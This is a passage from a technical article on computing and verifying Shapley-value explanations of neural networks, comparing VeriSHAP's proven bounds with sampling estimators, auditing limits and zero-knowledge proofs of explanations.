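A ReLU network is linear in any region where none of its ReLUs switches on or off. If no ReLU switches anywhere in a group's box, whether feature $i$ is present or missing, then feature $i$ adds the same amount to every coalition in the group, so the group doesn't have to be split further, however many coalitions it contains. With several background records, the no-switching condition must hold for each record.

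Finishing early requires the contribution to be constant within each group. Boetius and colleagues describe the condition as linearity, but that isn't enough. In the worked example, feature 1's contribution is $m_2$, which is linear, yet the first bounds are still $[0,1]$ because the theorem uses only the smallest and largest contributions in a group. A program could do better by averaging the linear bounds over the group's coalitions before turning them into an interval, which would give $\tfrac12$ in the first round.

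### One calculation for all features

Running the algorithm separately for each feature repeats a lot of work, because each run considers the same coalitions. Boetius and colleagues' full algorithm therefore divides all $2^n$ coalitions into groups and bounds the value function $v$ on each group, instead of bounding one feature's contribution. A Shapley value is a weighted average of $v$ over coalitions that include the feature, minus a weighted average over those that don't. The algorithm computes a lower bound on the Shapley value by using the lower bounds on $v$ in the first average and the upper bounds in the second. It does the opposite for the upper bound.

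The shared version starts with wider bounds. In the example, $v$ lies between 0 and 1, so each Shapley value starts between −1 and 1:

| Step | Bounds for feature 1 | Bounds for feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One group | $[-1, 1]$ | $[-1, 1]$ |
| Split on feature 2 | $[-\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ | $[0, 1]$ |
| Split the coalitions that include feature 2 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ |

The program never has to split the coalitions that exclude feature 2, because a single bound proves that the output for all of them is 0 with or without feature 1.

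Efficiency can tighten the bounds with almost no extra computation. The two Shapley values must add up to 1, so after the first split, feature 1's value can't be below 0 and feature 2's can't be below $\tfrac12$. This narrows the second row to $[0, \tfrac12]$ and $[\tfrac12, 1]$.

The shared version loses the one-feature version's guarantee for linear models. If every feature of a linear model affects the output, adding a feature always changes $v$, so the bounds on $v$ meet only when a group contains a single coalition. Computing exact Shapley values then requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, whereas the one-feature version needs one round per feature. The shared version saves time when large groups of coalitions have the same value.

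### How far the method scales

Boetius and colleagues showed how large this saving can be with a convolutional network trained on MNIST. They explained the network's score for "4" on an image of a "2", using an 8-by-8 grid of patches and a baseline of zeros. The 64 patches have more than $10^{19}$ coalitions, but VeriSHAP found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds, and the bounds already showed the pattern of the attributions after 25 seconds. The calculation took 512 rounds of at most 4,096 splits each, or at most about 2 million splits. Boetius and colleagues explain that this was enough because the value function was constant across many coalitions. The bounds on $v$ met for every group the program finished with before the group had shrunk to one coalition.

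The choice of baseline probably made the problem easier. MNIST digits have a wide black border, and if black pixels have the value zero, replacing a black patch with the baseline leaves the image unchanged. Each such patch halves the number of distinct inputs, so $10^{19}$ overstates the difficulty.

On tabular data, Boetius and colleagues compared VeriSHAP with an optimized program from the SHAP software package that evaluates every coalition. They used 100 background records and a limit of ten minutes. The table gives the median time over ten inputs for each dataset. "Within 10%" means that the distance from each bound to the middle of its interval is at most 10% of the model's output.

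| Dataset | Features | Every coalition | VeriSHAP, within 10% | VeriSHAP, within 1% | VeriSHAP, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | – | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | – | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | – | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | – | 37 s | 322 s | – |
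| Breast cancer | 30 | – | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | – | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | – | 13 s | – | – |

Evaluating every coalition was faster than VeriSHAP for up to 20 features but ran out of GPU memory on the larger problems. VeriSHAP found exact values for up to 25 features ($2^{25}$ coalitions) and bounds within 10% for up to 60 features.

VeriSHAP couldn't find tight bounds on three other datasets: hepatitis C with 28 features, lung cancer with 56 and online news with 58. The lung cancer network had only two hidden layers of four neurons, yet VeriSHAP did find tight bounds for the 60-feature sonar data, whose network had two layers of 32. So neither the number of features nor the number of neurons reliably predicts whether the method will work. The width of the first bounds is a better guide. On a logarithmic scale, it had a correlation of 0.956 with the number of groups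 needed to get within 10%, so a user can often tell after one round that the method won't find tight bounds.

The best settings depend on whether the user wants exact values or useful bounds quickly. On one automobile record, splitting the groups that add most to the gap took 52 seconds to get within 10% and 315 seconds to find the exact values. Splitting the groups that add least reached both points after 190 seconds, because it finishes some groups while leaving the bounds on others wide.

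Choosing a method of bound propagation involves a similar choice. After 400 seconds on one sonar record, simple interval propagation was only within 29% of the output. CROWN-IBP, which combines intervals with linear bounds and was used in the main experiments, was within 1.13%. The more precise α-CROWN was only within 1.37%, because its rounds took longer and it completed fewer of them.

Boetius and colleagues also trained networks with different activation functions on the mushroom data:

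| Network | Within 10% | Within 1% | Within 0.1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 17 s | 20 s | 24 s | 25 s |
| Swish | 18 s | 35 s | 56 s | 70 s |
| tanh | 19 s | 37 s | 61 s | 670 s |
| ReLU with residual connections | 72 s | 135 s | 188 s | 199 s |

Networks that use swish or tanh aren't made of linear pieces, because both functions are smooth curves. VeriSHAP still found good bounds for them quickly, but for the tanh network, narrowing the bounds from 0.1% to the exact values took another ten minutes.

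One experiment tested the effect of size by varying the number of neurons in a single hidden layer from 1 to 32,768. The running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. The researchers attribute this to the time depending mainly on how complicated the network's behavior is, and only indirectly on its size. But eight neurons were already enough to classify every mushroom correctly, so the larger networks may have learned much the same function. The experiment shows that each additional neuron adds little running time when it doesn't make the function more complicated, but on a harder task additional neurons might do so.

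Boetius and colleagues expect VeriSHAP to handle larger problems as verifiers improve. A yearly contest tests verifiers' scalability and speed, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest one. However, the comparison with α-CROWN shows that tighter bounds help VeriSHAP only if they don't take too long to compute. In November 2026, Refaeli and colleagues, two of whom also worked on VeriSHAP, noted that state-of-the-art networks remain out of reach. By early December, no published work appeared to have extended VeriSHAP or contested its results.

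### What the bounds prove

If the bounds on a Shapley value have the same sign, the value must have that sign too. The bounds always determine the sign if the gap between them is smaller than the true value's distance from zero.

Bounds within 10% of the output are less informative when there are many features. Suppose 60 features have positive Shapley values that add up to the output. The average value is then 1.7% of the output, but each interval can be 20% wide. Such bounds can identify a few dominant features, but they may not determine the signs of most others. Even the bounds within 1.13% reached on the sonar record allow intervals 2.26% wide, which might not determine the sign of an average value.

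Two intervals that don't overlap prove which feature has the larger Shapley value. If they do overlap, the order remains open, and comparing their midpoints doesn't settle it, because the true value can be anywhere in the interval. An analyst can sometimes do better by bounding the difference between the two Shapley values directly. This difference is a weighted average of

$$v(S \cup \{1\}) - v(S \cup \{2\})$$

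over the coalitions $S$ of the other features, so the same technique applies. In the worked example there are no other features, and the difference is $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) = 0$. Two evaluations of the network thus prove that the features have equal Shapley values, which overlapping intervals can't do.

The proof covers one output for one input, with one set of background data. If the background data are 100 records from a larger population, the interval contains the Shapley value computed with those 100 records, but another sample could give a value outside it.

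VeriSHAP's interval for one input may not hold for similar inputs. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) notes that small, realistic changes to an input can shift Shapley values a lot, and proposes intervals for decision trees and random forests that show how much the attributions could change. VeriSHAP's intervals describe only the uncertainty left in the calculation, so they can shrink to a single point even when a slightly different input would have very different attributions.

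Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem still applies too, so a proven sign doesn't show whether raising the feature slightly would raise the output.

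## When analysis can replace sampling

Most people who compute SHAP values for a neural network estimate them by evaluating the model on a random sample of coalitions, rather than using a verifier. Sampling needs only black-box access, works for models of any size and sometimes has error guarantees. Analyzing the weights is therefore worthwhile only when it gives a more accurate answer or supports a guarantee that sampling can't.

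### How the estimators work

The simplest estimator averages a feature's marginal contributions over random coalitions. Halving its typical error takes four times as many samples, and each evaluation helps to estimate only one feature. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, describe *maximum sample reuse*, which uses each coalition's value in every feature's estimate. The value is added if the feature is in the coalition and subtracted if it isn't. This makes the estimates noisier. If a model values a house at about $500,000 and each feature moves the price by a few thousand dollars, the estimator has to find differences of a few thousand by averaging numbers of around 500,000.

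KernelSHAP reuses samples with less noise by treating the problem as a regression. The Shapley values are the numbers that minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w_{|S|}\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w_s = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

among all attributions that satisfy efficiency. In other words, they are the best additive approximation to the value function under these weights. KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probability proportional to their weights and fits the approximation to that sample. If the features don't interact, the estimates are exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution.

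KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) replace them with *leverage scores*, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression. They prove that a coalition of size $s$ has the score $1/\binom{n}{s}$, so the scores of all $2^n$ coalitions don't have to be computed one by one. Their estimator, Leverage SHAP, can therefore pick a size from 1 to $n-1$ with equal probability and then a random coalition of that size. With 20 features, KernelSHAP instead draws coalitions of one feature about five times as often as coalitions of ten.

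Leverage SHAP has a proven error bound. If the number of evaluations is at least proportional to $n\log(n/\delta) + n/(\varepsilon\delta)$, then with probability $1-\delta$,

$$\lVert\hat\phi - \phi\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat\phi$ is the estimate and $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive approximation fits the value function. Strong interactions make $\gamma$ large. The theorem doesn't give the constant of proportionality, and finding $\gamma$ exactly would require every coalition, so a user can't turn the bound into a sample size. In experiments on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software package. Both programs also evaluate the complement of every coalition they draw, which cut Leverage SHAP's error by a factor of roughly four or more. Musco and Witter note that Tyler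 Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees for KernelSHAP too.

Witter and colleagues' own estimators start from a simpler function $g$, either linear or a tree ensemble, fitted to the sampled coalition values. By linearity,

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g).$$

Because $g$ belongs to a tractable class, a program can compute the first term exactly and estimate only the second by maximum sample reuse. In the house example, if $g$ comes within $5,000 of every coalition's price, the program averages numbers of up to 5,000 instead of around 500,000, and the sampling error shrinks about a hundredfold.

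Fitting $g$ and estimating the remainder on the same coalitions can bias the result, because $g$ fits those coalitions unusually well. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts, fit $g$ on nine and estimate the remainder on the tenth, then repeat this for each part and average the estimates, which makes the result unbiased. With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree-based version had an average squared error 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

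For datasets with 30 or more features, however, the model being explained was itself a random forest, which trees are well suited to approximate. Boetius and colleagues tested the estimators on neural networks, using VeriSHAP's exact values as the reference. Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree-based estimator's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

### A sample size in numbers

Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, give a bound with explicit constants for an unbiased relative of KernelSHAP. Suppose every coalition's value lies between $-C$ and $C$. For Shapley values, their formula works out to

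$$T = \frac{4nDC^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}, \qquad D = \Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(n-s)}}\Bigr)^2.$$

With $T$ evaluations, the error vector $\hat\phi - \phi$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, so no single value is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The factor $D$ stays below $\pi^2$ however many features there are. For $C = 1$ and 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

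| Features | Error $\varepsilon$ | Evaluations needed | Coalitions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.1 | 206,000 | 4.2 million |
| 22 | 0.01 | 20.6 million | 4.2 million |
| 60 | 0.1 | 676,000 | about $10^{18}$ |

The required sample size depends much less on the number of features than on the precision. Going from 22 features to 60 multiplies the number of coalitions by more than 200 billion but only about triples the sample. A tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many evaluations. With 22 features, evaluating every coalition takes less computation than meeting the bound for any error below about 0.022. If the value function averages over 100 background records, each evaluation takes 100 runs of the model.

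The bound holds for the worst value function within the limits, so actual errors are usually smaller. Li and colleagues reduce them further by subtracting a function whose Shapley values are all zero, chosen during sampling to make the remaining values small. The simplest such function is a constant. In the house example, subtracting $500,000 from every coalition's value leaves the Shapley values unchanged but removes most of the noise.

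Even this sampling guarantee can depend on knowing the weights, because it requires a limit $C$ that no coalition exceeds. If the model outputs a probability, $C = 1$ is always valid. If it outputs an unbounded score, queries can't establish that a proposed $C$ holds for every coalition, but a verifier can use the weights to compute a valid limit for all coalitions at once.

### Estimates compared with proven values

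Boetius and colleagues ran two estimators on three networks for which VeriSHAP had found exact values. They increased the sample size until the estimators ran out of GPU memory and repeated each run 100 times. The table gives the times at the largest feasible sample size.

| Dataset | VeriSHAP, exact | KernelSHAP, 100 runs | Tree-based estimator, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 25 s | 346 s | 895 s |
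| Credit default | 133 s | 123 s | 132 s |
| Automobile | 316 s | 351 s | 341 s |

Neither estimator matched VeriSHAP's accuracy, but a single KernelSHAP run on the mushroom data took only about 3.5 seconds, compared with 25 for VeriSHAP. Boetius and colleagues count 100 runs because they can't tell from one run how much the estimates vary.

The choice of 100 runs favors VeriSHAP. Ten runs would give a rough idea of the spread in about 35 seconds. Averaging 100 runs should also cancel much of the random error, but the comparison uses the errors of individual runs. The mushroom network is also tiny, with 22 inputs and eight hidden neurons. The comparison suggests that proven values are competitive with sampling on small networks when a user needs high accuracy and must know how accurate the result is.

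Exact values are also useful for checking an estimator. An analyst can compute them for a few inputs, see which estimator and sample size come close enough, and use that estimator and sample size for the rest. Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend the same approach for choosing the number of steps in Integrated Gradients. The results apply to the other inputs only if they are similar to those tested.

### Four conditions for replacing an estimate

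An exact or proven value can replace an estimate when four conditions hold:

1. Someone has fixed the value function in advance. For $x_1 + 2x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the exact Shapley value of feature 1 ranged from 0 to 2 depending on the value function, a far larger difference than most sampling errors. A provider who chooses the value function after seeing the results can also pick the most flattering one.
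2. The analyst knows the input distribution. Baseline SHAP doesn't need one. For interventional and conditional SHAP, the analyst needs a formula for the distribution or a complete list of the population.
3. The model has a structure that makes exact values tractable, such as a sum of trees, or a verifier can find tight enough bounds. How tight they have to be depends on the decision.
4. The property answers the user's question. An applicant who asks whether another $2,000 of income would change the decision needs one run of the model with the higher income. A more precise Shapley value doesn't help.

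### Exact for the background data, estimated for the population

The condition on the input distribution is easy to overlook because a program that averages over background data can print exact values without a warning. Those values are exact for the background data, but if that data is a sample from a larger population, they are only estimates for the population.

The size of this error follows from linearity. An interventional Shapley value is the average of the baseline Shapley values computed with each background record in turn. If those have variance $\sigma^2$ across the population, then the average over $m$ independently drawn records has variance

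$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Take the fever-and-cough example with correlated symptoms. For a patient with both, fever's baseline value is 40 against the 40% of the population who have neither symptom, 80 against the 10% who have only a cough, and 0 against the rest. The population average is 24, the variance is

$$0.4 \times 40^2 + 0.1 \times 80^2 - 24^2 = 704,$$

and the standard deviation is about 26.5. With 100 background records, the exact interventional value for the sample therefore has a standard error of 2.65, or 11% of the true value. Reducing that to 0.265 takes 10,000 records.

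The error can also create a ranking where none exists. Fever and cough have the same value in this population, but in a sample of 100 the difference between their values has a standard deviation of about 3.6. Unless the sample happens to contain equal numbers of patients with each symptom alone, one symptom will rank above the other. A verifier could prove that ranking for the sample, but the ranking would still be wrong for the population.

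An analyst can make a claim about the population by adding a statistical margin. Each record's value for fever lies between 0 and 80, so by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded numbers, 473 records are enough to bring the average within 5 of the population value with 95% probability. For a neural network, bound propagation can provide the range that the inequality needs. The guarantee about the population is still statistical, even if the calculation for each record is exact.

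### Expected outputs computed from the weights

If a formula describes the input distribution, background data may not be necessary. For example, a single ReLU whose input follows a standard normal distribution has an expected output of exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$, whereas an average over 100 random inputs has a standard error of about 0.058, or 15% of the true value. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) extended this kind of calculation to whole networks.

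One method estimates the distribution of each layer's activations without running any sample inputs through the network. It describes the activations by their *cumulants*, numbers that summarize a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. The method starts with the cumulants of the input and uses the weights to calculate those of each layer in turn. It approximates each activation function by a series of polynomials and keeps only the leading terms.

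For networks with random weights, Gaussian inputs, polynomial activation functions and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given, sufficiently small mean squared error. The advantage grows in proportion to the network's width. They also tested ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. In the current code, however, a small fraction of these operations takes up most of the running time.

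The cumulant method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. In one test, sampling could process 5,695 inputs with about the same computation, so it would usually miss an event with a probability far below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that with a relative error under 30%.

The value function of interventional SHAP is also an expected output, with some features held fixed. For independent Gaussian features, fixing one sets its mean to its actual value and its variance to zero, so the same kind of calculation could in principle estimate a coalition's value without background data. Wu and colleagues don't test this, and their guarantees wouldn't carry over to most models in use because they apply to networks at initialization, before training gives the weights any structure. The guarantees also cover only the average error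 over random weights, not the error of any one network. The paper leaves open how to handle trained networks and input distributions known only through samples, which is the usual situation for a lender with a file of past applicants.

### Where sampling is enough

Sampling can answer questions about proportions with a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's size. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) ask how often a prediction survives when features are added to an explanation, which is a set of features that keep their values while the rest are masked. In one of their examples, the features chosen for a photograph of a loggerhead turtle were enough for the model to classify it correctly, but adding three more changed the prediction to "coral reef".

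The *stability rate* is the share of all possible additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate it, a program draws $N$ random additions and counts how many preserve the prediction. The estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this takes 150 samples, whether the image has a hundred features or a million. Jin and colleagues' method doesn't need to alter the model. An earlier method, MuS, guarantees that no addition up to a certain size changes the prediction, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed model, which averages predictions over randomly masked inputs. Heavy smoothing makes the model less accurate, and the guaranteed sizes are often small.

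Random sampling can also be used to test for *hard stability*, which requires every addition to preserve the prediction. If 22 random additions all preserve it, then with 90% confidence at most 10% of additions change it. This is a much weaker guarantee than hard stability. Suppose 100 features are missing, up to $r = 3$ can be added at once, and one feature changes the prediction whenever it is added. Only about 3% of the possible additions include that feature, so 22 samples will miss it about half the time. Adding each of the 100 features on its own would find it with certainty, also without access to the weights. Queries can prove a claim about every case when there are few enough cases to check them all.

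Global sufficient reasons over a fixed dataset are another example. Once a program has run the model on every record, it only has to count, so access to the weights helps only if the guarantee must also cover inputs outside the dataset.

### Who can check a guarantee

A proof by the model's owner doesn't help an applicant who can't check it, but some claims can be checked with very little access to the model. If a lender says that a certain change to the application would reverse the decision, one run of the model is enough to check. If the lender says that certain features guarantee the decision, one counterexample refutes the claim, though proving it over a continuous region requires a verifier. An auditor who can choose queries and knows the value function can also recompute a SHAP estimate, using the sample sizes given above.

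Applicants who pool their decisions and explanations can learn less about the model, because they can't choose the inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg study this case in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024). They treat an explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that should agree with the model there. The auditor sees the model's predictions and explanations at randomly drawn inputs and tries to estimate how often an explanation's classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of its region.

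The main obstacle is the *locality* $\lambda$, the smallest probability that a random input falls in an explanation's region. To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs in the same region, and those are rare when $\lambda$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, then for any auditing method there are a classifier and a set of explanations for which the method fails with probability at least one third whenever it sees at most

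$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1 - c_1\varepsilon}}$$

inputs, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the required data therefore grow roughly as $1/\lambda$. A matching upper bound shows that auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also show how small the regions can get. In their example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation within a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, which is about one input in 69 trillion with 30 features.

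The lower bound holds even for the simplest explanations in the framework, which are boxes where the prediction should stay constant. A sufficient reason has the same form. If it fixes a continuous feature such as income at its exact value, a random applicant will almost never fall in the box, so pooled data can hardly test it. The framework doesn't cover SHAP, because a Shapley value doesn't specify a region or a local classifier. The theorem therefore doesn't show that SHAP values are hard to audit, but applicants still can't recompute them from pooled decisions.

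Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Owners often refuse because the model is valuable or confidential. A *zero-knowledge proof* offers a way around this, since it convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the technique to explanations:

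1. The bank publishes a cryptographic *commitment* to its weights, a short string that doesn't reveal them but prevents the bank from changing them later. The network's architecture is public.
2. A customer submits an application and a random number. The program combines this with a random number that the bank committed to earlier, so neither side can choose convenient samples.
3. The bank returns a prediction, an explanation, and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed weights with the agreed algorithm.
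4. The customer's computer checks the proof without seeing the weights.

A bank that must prove how it computed an explanation can't make decisions with one model and explain them with a more innocuous-looking one. The bank computes the explanation with LIME, which samples points around the input and fits a linear model to the network's outputs there. Proving every step of that fit would be slow, so the bank computes the fit in the ordinary way and proves only that it is close enough to optimal. For small neural networks, a proof took at most 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was 13 kilobytes in size.

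The proof establishes that the bank followed the procedure, but not that LIME's linear model describes the network well or answers the customer's question. Yadav and colleagues don't cover SHAP, but zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover any claim that a program can check efficiently from the secret data. A bank could prove that it computed a SHAP estimate or a verifier's bounds correctly, provided it also committed to the background data. The computation needed for the proof would depend on the length of the calculation, and VeriSHAP can need millions of splits.

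### Guarantees by situation

| Situation | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model or regression tree ensemble with readable weights and fixed background data | Formula or interventional TreeSHAP | Exact Shapley values for that background data |
| Any model with up to about 20 features, chosen queries | Evaluate every coalition | Exact Shapley values for the chosen value function |
| Small neural network with readable weights | VeriSHAP | Proven intervals, sometimes exact values |
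| Large neural network, chosen queries | Sampling estimators | Error bound with a stated probability, if the outputs have a known limit |
| Background data sampled from a larger population | Exact values or proven bounds, plus a statistical margin | Error bound for the population with a stated probability |
| Wide random network with Gaussian inputs | Cumulants computed from the weights | Small expected error, averaged over random weights |
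| Explanation to which features may be added | Random additions | Share of additions that preserve the prediction, within a stated error |
| Predictions across a fixed dataset | Run the model on every record and count | Exact for the dataset, none for other inputs |
| Pooled decisions and local explanations at random inputs | Compare explanations with nearby decisions | Estimated rate of bad explanations if the regions are large, otherwise none |
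| Confidential model with committed weights | Zero-knowledge proof | The owner computed the explanation as agreed |
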